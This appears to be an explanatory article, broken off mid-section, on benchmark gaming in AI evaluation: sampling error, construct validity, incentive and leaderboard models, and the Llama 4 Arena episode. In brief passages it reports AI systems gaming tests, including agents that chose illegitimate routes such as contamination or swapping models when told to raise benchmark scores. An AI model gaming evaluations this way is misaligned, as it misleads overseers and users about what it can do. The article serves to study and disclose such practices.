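# Benchmark gaming in AI evaluation, and how disclosing methods and results protects trust

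## What a benchmark score claims and what counts as gaming it

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule that researchers use to compare AI models. A grader marks each model's attempts, and whoever ran the test publishes the result, usually as a single percentage. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt traces the practice to pattern-recognition research in the late 1950s. It became central to the field in the 2010s with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which companies competed to build the best image classifier. Most benchmarks now test language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the rulers of AI "in both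 senses of the word", because people measure with them and the results steer what the field does next.

Benchmark gaming means raising a model's score without a matching improvement in the ability that readers think the score measures. A developer can do this by training the model on the test questions, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result, or by building software that helps the model with one particular test. One proposed protection is disclosure, which means publishing how the evaluator ran the test, what it found and who had an interest in the outcome. But disclosure can also make gaming easier, because developers can train on any test questions that an evaluator publishes.

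### The parts of an evaluation

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a simple example with all the parts of a benchmark. The test items are the questions and their correct answers. The grader decides whether an answer counts as correct, and here it is a short program that finds the letter the model chose. The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools, time and attempts.

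The harness for GPQA-Diamond does little more than wrap each question in an instruction, but evaluators still do this differently. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, compares four public versions of the harness. They word the instruction differently, and their default temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature for gpt-oss, an openly available OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though with only 198 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

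Coding benchmarks grade a model by running its program against a suite of software tests, while open-ended tasks often need a second language model or a person as judge. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, 17% on a judge model and 13% on human ratings.

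A model's name does not fully identify what an evaluator tested. Results can also depend on the model's version, the company that hosts it, and settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before it answers. In Epoch AI's tests of gpt-oss, one hosting service never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the low, medium and high levels all performed the same.

The last part is aggregation, the rule that turns many graded attempts into one score. An evaluator may average over all attempts, take the majority answer, or count an item as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each item on each try. It scores about 50% on one attempt per item and about 97% if one success in five is enough. These figures measure different things, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a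 ten-member group of governments, asks evaluators in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to document the rule along with the score. Evaluators may also leave some items out of the total. OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, because of trouble with the computing environment.

### Who publishes scores and who relies on them

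Developers publish scores in the papers and blog posts that accompany a new model. Leaderboards are public rankings that gather scores for many models. Arena, the best-known leaderboard that doesn't use a fixed test, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Universities, government institutes and independent groups also act as outside evaluators. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from official leaderboards and primary sources.

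The people who read benchmark scores are a more mixed group than those who publish them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Hardt describes chief executives reciting their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. Regulators use benchmarks too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), points out that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Few of these readers will look at a test item, so they have to infer what a score means from the number and the name of the ability beside it.

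### From 83 correct answers to a general claim

Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 items correctly, and a reader concludes that it is good at X. The reader has inferred that the model would do about as well on similar items, which may be wrong because chance affects the score on any 100 items. The reader has also inferred that doing well on such items means being good at X, but the test may not match that ability.

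NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A reader who wants to use the model almost always cares about generalized accuracy, and the 100 items are only a sample of those wider questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its method on the same idea, treating a benchmark's questions as drawn from a larger, unseen population.

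The size of the sampling error follows from a short calculation. Let θ be the share of all similar questions that the model would answer correctly. Each item yields 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single result has variance θ(1 − θ). If the items are independent draws, the average of N of them has variance θ(1 − θ)/N. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and θ:

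SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/N)

θ is unknown, so a common shortcut is to substitute the observed 0.83, which gives a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or about 0.038. For large samples, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of θ in 95% of cases. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 83 plus or minus about 7 points, or roughly 76 to 90. This is the range of scores consistent with the result, given chance variation.

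The shortcut is slightly wrong, because the standard error depends on θ and not on the observed score. The Wilson interval, a method from 1927, corrects for this by asking which values of θ would make a score of 0.83 unsurprising. It keeps every θ for which

|0.83 − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/100)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation with solutions at about 0.745 and 0.891, so the interval runs from roughly 74 to 89. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives the same range for this example. The interval extends further below 83 than above it because results vary more for a model nearer the middle of the scale.

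The correction matters on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true θ, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 items, the shortcut's nominal 95% intervals contained θ only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every item right, the shortcut fails completely because its formula gives an error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for items graded right or wrong.

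Suppose a second model scores 87. Its interval runs from about 79 to 92 and overlaps heavily with the first model's. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the gap between the scores is too large to be explained by chance, so a better check is an interval for the difference. If the models answered separate sets of 100 items, the variances add, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and the interval runs from 6 points in favour of the first model to 14 in favour of the second. Zero is well inside that interval, so the gap could be due to chance. Distinguishing a four-point gap from chance at this score level would take about 610 items per model.

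Usually both models answer the same items, and Miller advises comparing them question by question, which removes the effect of drawing an easy or a hard set. Even this comparison gives the ranking here little support. In the case most favourable to the second model, it correctly answers every item the first does and four more. If two equally able models disagreed on four items, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. The second model did better on these 100 items, but that is weak evidence that it would do better on another 100.

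These calculations make most real benchmarks look more precise than they are, because they treat the items as independent random draws. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling. Items also come in clusters. If 100 reading questions cover 20 passages, and a model tends to get a whole passage right or wrong, the test holds little more information than 20 separate questions would, and the margin of 7 points can grow to 16. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a stated margin of 7 points were too small by that much, the real margin would be about 12 to 18.

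Many published comparisons report no margin of error. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for such tests, re-analysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. None of this is gaming, since a developer who announces a two-point lead on a small test may simply have been lucky.

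### When the test and the ability come apart

Adding items to a benchmark reduces the error from chance, but it doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Such a benchmark lacks construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. The word "construct" comes from psychology and refers to something that can't be measured directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Researchers have to choose tasks to stand in for it.

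GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, shows how a score can differ from the ability it is meant to measure. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the grader checks for an exact match with the stored answer. A model that reasons well can still fail an item because it misread the problem or made an arithmetic mistake, and a model can pass because it has seen the problem before. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths but less clearly valid for the "logical reasoning" that people read into it, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broader one.

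One check is whether scores correlate as the theory predicts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, both mathematics benchmarks. If both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity), and the two should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, the scores may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

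A related concern is external validity, or whether test results carry over to real use. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and that only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Chance and mismatch fit into one line. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an economic model of benchmarking, treats a score as a public signal of a quality that nobody observes directly, and allows for a predictable wedge between the two. In simplified form:

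score = ability + bias + chance error

Bias in a benchmark score may come from contamination (the presence of test items or their answers in the training data), deliberate optimisation for the test, or quirks of the test itself. A confidence interval accounts only for chance error, not for this bias.

### What counts as gaming

In these terms, gaming is an act that is aimed at the test and raises the bias. The developer or the evaluator can do it, and so can the model itself, for example by passing a task during the test with a method the task forbids. Gaming is also a matter of degree. If a change in training adds ten points to a score, and improved ability accounts for four of them, the other six are due to gaming.

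Real improvement raises both the score and the ability it measures, and it can come from people who care only about the score. ImageNet is the best evidence. After years of fierce competition on it, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, when they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures do not carry over like this, even between similar datasets. Competition had therefore produced better classifiers, and their ranking was more reliable than any individual percentage. Optimising for a benchmark can produce an honest result despite Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

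Accidental contamination inflates a benchmark score even when no one targets the test. Developers train language models on vast quantities of web text, and some of that text contains benchmark questions. Bean and colleagues consider such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Readers should discount the score by as much as if the contamination had been deliberate. It becomes gaming when the developer finds the overlap and publishes the score without mentioning it.

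A badly built test can inflate scores even when nobody is gaming it. Eriksson and colleagues recount how a medical image model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the training images that showed the condition also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed those images. Its developers didn't know it relied on the drains, so this was a failure of construct validity. It would have been gaming if they had deliberately trained the model to look for them.

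Fraud means publishing a number that no run produced, or describing a run that never took place. A gamed score, by contrast, is normally a true report of a real run. Anyone who repeats the run will get much the same number, so replication usually can't detect gaming. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its independent runs, and found that most agreed closely and that systematic overstatement was rare. This is good evidence against invented numbers, at least on one prominent test, but it doesn't show whether models had memorised the answers. A model that had memorised the answers to all 198 questions would do as well in Epoch AI's run as in the developer's.

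### Why the definition leaves out intent

Intent to mislead is hard to establish from outside because deliberate and accidental contamination leave similar traces, and only the developer has the evidence that would distinguish them, such as data filters, internal messages and the results of abandoned runs. Eriksson and colleagues note that full documentation of test procedures is far from standard, especially for proprietary models. Outsiders often have to rely on suspicion instead of proof. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), for instance, can report only an assumption that developers tailor their methods to SWE-bench, the family of coding tests that includes SWE-bench Verified.

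Bean and colleagues describe how, when a whole field works on one test for years, researchers keep the techniques that score well on it and drop the others, until the surviving methods suit that test in particular. The effect resembles contamination, even though each choice was reasonable. The problem is much older in human testing. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists coaching, teaching to the test and leaked questions among its familiar forms, and warns that a benchmark may end up measuring familiarity with its own structure.

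The definition depends on whether an act was directed at the test, which is a matter of procedure that can be checked from a list of runs, a training-data recipe or the harness code. Intent to deceive matters for blame and penalties, but an inflated score of 83 misleads a buyer by the same amount whatever the motive. If nobody can tell how test items got into the training data, one can defensibly say only that contamination inflated the score. Accusing anyone requires records of how it happened.

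### Hard cases

Two questions help decide whether a borderline practice counts as gaming. The first is whether the gain would hold on new items of the same kind or, in NIST's terms, whether generalized accuracy rose along with benchmark accuracy. The second is whether readers would interpret the score differently if they knew how the developer or evaluator had obtained it. The second question is needed because the definition of gaming depends on what people take a score to show.

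Many benchmarks come with a public training set, and developers have long trained their models on it. Hardt describes the rule as "anything goes on the training set", and developers then rank the models on separate test items. Because the models have not seen the test items, gains made this way carry over to other new items. The practice is fair as long as every competitor does it and every reader knows. Rankings mislead when only some of the models have trained for the task and readers take the result for a comparison of general ability. A worse model, Hardt writes, "may have simply crammed better for the test". The remedy in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay is to train every model on the same practice material before testing. If developers neither do this nor disclose which models trained on such material, the score counts as gamed for any claim broader than performance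 on the task itself.

A developer can legitimately release the best of several finished models. But if the developer chose that model by its benchmark score, some of its lead is luck, and that part disappears on new test items. Readers who knew how many models were compared would discount the score accordingly. Publishing the score as if it came from a single test is gaming. The developer can avoid this by retesting the chosen model on items that weren't used to select it and reporting that result.

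A harness built for one benchmark can raise a model's score without changing the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone moves the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The gain can be real, since a well-made harness may work just as well on fresh problems of the same type, but a customer who runs the model in other software will not get it. Tailoring the harness has a legitimate purpose, because a clumsy one hides what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts tailoring if evaluators tune on one set of items and report on another, typically the 20 to 30% that they have left untouched. It calls the failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. A score that meets this condition is a fair claim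 about the model and harness together if it names the harness, but it is gamed if it is reported under the model's name alone.

Training on tasks that resemble the test is the hardest of these cases, because it is also how anyone learns a skill. A model that has practised on thousands of programming problems may simply be better at programming. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that when developers choose training examples that look very much like the test, the effects are close to memorisation. New test items help less here than in other cases, because a model drilled on the old format will also do well on new items that share it, such as items from the same few software projects or in the same style of multiple choice. A better check is to test the same ability with tasks that look different. If a model's score jumps on one mathematics benchmark but not on others, most of the jump came from familiarity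 with that test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places results from many benchmarks on a common scale, tried a version of this check. It estimated each model's capability once from benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for and once from the rest, then compared the gap between the two estimates with the gaps produced by random splits of the benchmarks. The gap was not much larger than chance. That counts against the view that gaming accounts for most of the apparent progress across benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about any single score, because an average over many benchmarks can hide a large distortion on one, and because the method depends on knowing which benchmarks developers optimised for.

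## Why developers optimise for published scores

### What a high score brings

Benchmark scores are a central part of product launches. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the week to 5 September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, wrote that someone looking only at the published benchmarks might rank Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task on its own. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 and much higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubted that ranking because companies often publish such results with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools.

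Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies decide which coding tools to buy using the same scores that AI labs use to promote their models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. The correlation doesn't show how many sales a higher rank brings, since a better model would attract more customers even if none of them looked at a leaderboard.

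Scores also help to attract investors, according to the literature that Eriksson and colleagues reviewed. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Benchmark results have also affected funding for the whole field. According to Quanta Magazine, poor results on a US defence agency's speech-recognition benchmark in 1987 helped to cause a long decline in AI funding, which ended after a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

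*The Benchmark Trap* lists prestige, downloads, citations and public trust among the rewards for the leading developer, and journalists among the people who rely on leaderboards. Prestige and citations probably also help developers recruit researchers, though the evidence for that is indirect.

Developers can also use scores to support claims of legal compliance. *The Benchmark Ceiling* notes that companies cite them in regulatory filings. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a significant part in showing that high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may instead want its model to score low to avoid safety regulation.

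Gaming can hurt developers when people notice it. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told an interviewer that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI faced criticism over FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it used to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which Epoch AI built, that the two kept their partnership secret until the launch, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders had to rely on its word.

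Developers benefit from high scores at launch and face the consequences of gaming them later, if at all. LeCun's remark appeared in the press in January 2026, long after the publicity for Llama 4 had ended.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in 1975. It begins once people know how others are assessing them, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* explains in Issues in Science and Technology. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, came later. Nahas's *Be Careful What You Wish For* attributes it to Strathern in 1997.

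A score is a good guide to ability as long as differences in ability cause most of the differences in score. Suppose the abilities of competing models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and other influences on their scores have a standard deviation of 3. If the two are unrelated, ability accounts for 10²/(10² + 3²), or 92%, of the variance in scores. Developers then train for the test, some much more than others, and the standard deviation of the other influences grows to 10. Ability now accounts for only 50% of the variance, although no model has become worse.

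The problem grows as models become more alike. If their abilities had a standard deviation of only 3 points, ability would account for 8% of the variation. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the top of the rankings is becoming more crowded, which makes this case more relevant.

Developers put effort into the score because the score is what earns the reward. *The Benchmark Ceiling* expresses a firm's payoff as:

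payoff = reward for the score − cost of quality and benchmark effort − cost of influence

A firm can raise its model's benchmark score by improving the model, by targeting the score without improving the model, or by persuading the benchmark's designers to include items that suit the firm's strengths. The reward for a higher score is the same in each case, so a firm that cares only about that reward will use whichever method takes the fewest resources for each extra point.

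*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) makes this precise. In its model, a benchmark designer publishes the weight of each item in the total score, and a lab then chooses how much of each kind of effort to make. The lab's best choice is

a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

where v is the list of item weights, A records how much each kind of effort improves each item, and C records how steeply the cost of each kind rises. The value of an improvement to users does not appear in the formula. If real improvement and drilling for the test add equally to the score, but the cost of real improvement rises four times as steeply, the lab will do four times as much drilling. The designer can anticipate this and choose weights that encourage more useful work.

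Published scores can misdirect even developers who make an honest effort. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which 13 benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than customers' needs justify, and sometimes give communication and safety too little. Developers who follow the scores therefore invest in a different mix of abilities than their customers need. The simulation assumes this mismatch, based on the benchmarks of 2023, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

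### A game between two developers

Competition can make gaming worthwhile even for developers who would prefer that nobody did it. Suppose two developers have equally good models that both score 80, and they compete for customers who will spend $100 million and look only at the score. With equal scores, each developer gets $50 million in sales. Either can spend $10 million on training for the test, which adds 5 points to its score without making the model more useful. A 5-point lead raises a developer's sales to $80 million and cuts its rival's to $20 million.

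The table shows each developer's earnings after the cost of gaming, in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B does not game | B games |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not game** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A games** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B does not game, A earns $70 million by gaming and $50 million otherwise. If B does game, A earns $40 million by gaming and $20 million otherwise. Either way, gaming earns A an extra $20 million, and the same is true for B. So both game, and each earns $40 million instead of the $50 million it would have earned if neither had. Both models now score 85, but they are still tied and are no better than before.

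This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The developers would gain from an agreement not to game benchmarks, but each would gain $20 million by secretly breaking it. An expected penalty of more than $20 million would remove the temptation, and that penalty depends partly on the chance of detection.

### When many developers compete for rank

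Real leaderboards have many competitors, and each can train for the test a little or a lot. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this as a game in which the benchmark designer first chooses how to run the test. The developers then simultaneously decide how much benchmark-specific training to do. Each developer receives a reward that depends on its model's rank, minus the cost of that training.

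In this game, every model's underlying ability is fixed. The developers know one another's abilities, but the designer doesn't. The game therefore can't show whether developers neglect real improvement, only whether they add training for the test on top of it. Chen and colleagues make several further assumptions:

- Each additional unit of training costs at least as much as the one before.
- A more able model scores higher after the same amount of training.
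- Training brings smaller and smaller gains, and the score eventually levels off.
- The extra training that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.
- Scores contain no chance error, and the weaker model doesn't win ties.

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer could do better by changing only how much it trains for the test. Chen and colleagues consider outcomes in which nobody chooses at random, and prove that any stable one must rank the models by ability. The weakest model then comes last whether or not its developer trains for the test, so that developer saves the money. The next-weakest model can stay ahead of it without such training, so its developer stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each model up to the strongest. The only possible stable outcome is therefore one in which nobody trains for the test.

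That outcome is stable only if, for every pair of neighbouring models,

cost of just overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

If this fails for even one pair, the game has no stable outcome. Suppose that first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and the weaker of two models can take the lead at a cost of 5. Its developer does so, and the stronger developer responds with some training of its own. They may keep overtaking each other for a while, but eventually the weaker developer can't profitably regain the lead. Its training then earns it nothing, so it stops. The stronger developer no longer needs to defend its position and stops as well, so the weaker one can again take the lead at little cost. The two-developer game above has a stable outcome only because gaming there is a single yes-or-no choice.

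Chen and colleagues expect this instability when models have similar scores, either because they have nearly mastered a test or because they all find it very hard. To see how little extra training a model might need to overtake another, they trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for ability and fitted curves to the results. According to these curves, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each (144 in total) could change the ranking.

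The designer can make overtaking harder by giving every model the same training before the test, as Hardt also recommends. After 3,000 shared steps, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. That figure comes from curves fitted for one family of models, so it is only a rough indication of scale. Shared training also uses the evaluator's computing time and may make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how quickly it adapts.

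### How many tasks a developer must train on

Gordienko and colleagues describe their work as complementary to this game. They take a leaderboard's scores as given and ask how many of its tasks a developer would need to train on to rank a chosen model first. They treat the leaderboard as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates, so training on a task is like bribing a voter to put one candidate first.

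They assume, in the manipulator's favour, that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100%, that this never harms its performance elsewhere, and that rival developers don't respond. They also assume that every task costs the same to train on.

Many leaderboards rank models by their average score. With m tasks, a model that trails the leader's average by D points needs m × D extra points in total. The developer gets there with the fewest tasks by choosing those on which the model has most room to improve. If G₁ is the largest possible gain, G₂ the next largest and so on, it needs the smallest k for which

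G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × D

Suppose a leaderboard averages scores across 57 tasks and a model is 5 points behind the leader. The model needs 285 more points in total. If it scores 60% on its weakest tasks, each can supply up to 40 points, so training on eight of them can be enough. Averages are easy to manipulate because large gains on a few tasks can make up for a small deficit on all the others.

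Ranking models by mean win rate makes it harder to reach first place by training on a few tasks. A model's mean win rate is the share of competing models it matches or beats on each task, averaged across all tasks. Once a model has passed all its rivals on a task, further gains on that task don't raise its score, so it has to overtake them on many tasks. Gordienko and colleagues compared four ranking rules on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would have to train on to reach first place under each rule.

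| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Matching or beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate on both benchmarks. Averaging is the easiest on MMLU, but two other rules are slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard. Models already near the top need less help than the median model. With averaging, training on at most five subjects would be enough for 14% of the models on MMLU and about 1% on BIG-Bench Hard. The confidence interval for the MMLU figure runs from 0 to 32% because so few developers are represented.

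Real manipulation would probably take more work, since training on leaked test items may bring only partial gains and can harm performance on other tasks. When models are ranked by mean win rate, adding or removing one model can change the order of the others. Partly for this reason, HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little practical protection, because standard software found exact answers for both of these leaderboards.

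### Gaming without a decision to deceive

The formal models describe developers who choose to game a benchmark, but a team can produce a gamed score without anyone choosing to. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. During development, it is a compass that only has to show whether a change improves the model. Afterwards, it is a certificate of how good the finished model is, so the level of the score matters too. If engineers use a benchmark as a compass for months and the company then publishes the final score as a certificate, the score may be too high even though everyone acted in good faith.

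Small choices can add up to a large distortion. Suppose a team makes 30 changes to its training data, prompts and answer formats, and keeps each one because it raises the score by 0.2 points. If all these gains come from quirks of the test, the final score is 6 points too high, even though no single change looks like gaming.

Internal targets make such choices more likely, because a score gives a team a definite goal. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means making one change after another to push a score up. Lambert says that developers have a much clearer method for this than for creating meaningful tests of the most advanced models. Eriksson and colleagues note that advice on scoring well also circulates online. A new team can therefore pick up these habits without knowing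 which of them exploit the test.

Automated training removes some of the remaining human judgement. *To Train or To Game* discusses an experiment in which AI agents had to raise other models' benchmark scores by training them further, and the easiest way to do so was often illegitimate. When the researchers detected contamination or a substituted model, they reset the result to the original model's score. Issues in Science and Technology argues that people often ignore even obvious ways to exploit a measure, while an AI model will not. A developer that tells an agent to raise scores on benchmark-like tasks may therefore get a gamed result that no employee asked for or knows about.

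### What holds developers back

Customers can test models on their own work, which reduces the value of a published score. In the two-developer game, suppose that customers making up a share t of the market do this, find the models equally good and split their spending evenly. Gaming then brings in an extra $30 million × (1 − t) and still costs $10 million, so it is profitable as long as less than two-thirds of the market runs its own tests. Customers who can't afford to run tests still rely on published scores.

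Reputation matters more to a developer that expects to sell many models to the same customers. The game above has only one round, but real developers release new models every few months. A company caught inflating one score will find it harder to convince people that the next is accurate. Some developers also give up benchmarks on which their models score well. OpenAI, for example, retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it, as Ganhotra recounts.

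Developers have a strong incentive to game benchmarks, but that does not show how much gaming happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no statistically significant sign of it across benchmarks as a whole. Competition also has not made all developers focus on the same abilities. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* found that some have kept distinct strengths over time, even as overall performance at the top has become more similar.

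## Testing many versions and publishing the best score

A developer can raise its published score without training on the test by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. The best-documented case of such selective reporting is on Arena, where Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it launched Llama 4.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena, which earlier went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena, calls each of these contests a battle. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a rating R. It assumes that the chance of model A beating model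 B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has a rating of 1,300 and B has a rating of 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of their battles. The higher-rated model should win 91% of battles with a gap of 400 points and 51.4% with a gap of 10.

Arena runs this calculation in reverse, looking for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If there were only two models and A had won 640 of 1,000 battles, the gap would be 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer finds all the ratings together. The method can also compare models that were never paired in a battle. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C in 76% of battles.

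Each rating has a chance error, because different users would have cast different votes. For a model that has fought n battles against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, the standard error is 2/√n in the units of the underlying statistics (log-odds). One of those units equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points, so

SE ≈ 347/√n

This gives a standard error of about 10 points after 1,200 votes and about 6 points after 3,000. In 2025 Arena also used confidence intervals when assigning ranks, so two models with overlapping intervals could share a rank.

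### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two models anyone could download. Meta's launch post gave Maverick an Arena rating of 1,417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". That rating put Maverick second, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers then discovered the version on Arena was not the one they could download. The ranked version was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality".

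Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In them, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena's style control setting adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting. With it on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

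Arena then tested the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, a fall of 30 places. AINews noted that it finished behind several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but The Decoder cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal.

Arena wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena also promised to revise its rules. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the full passage on his blog (Willison, 2025).

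Meta told reporters that it often experiments with many versions of a model. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to services that were still setting up the models. These answers did not resolve the complaint that the model rated on Arena was different from the one available for download. Meta had briefly disclosed that the ranked version was experimental, but not how many other versions it had tried.

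### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, estimated that number later the same month. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They had learned about private testing through Cohere's submissions, which gave them unusually good access to the facts, but they also had an interest in the outcome.

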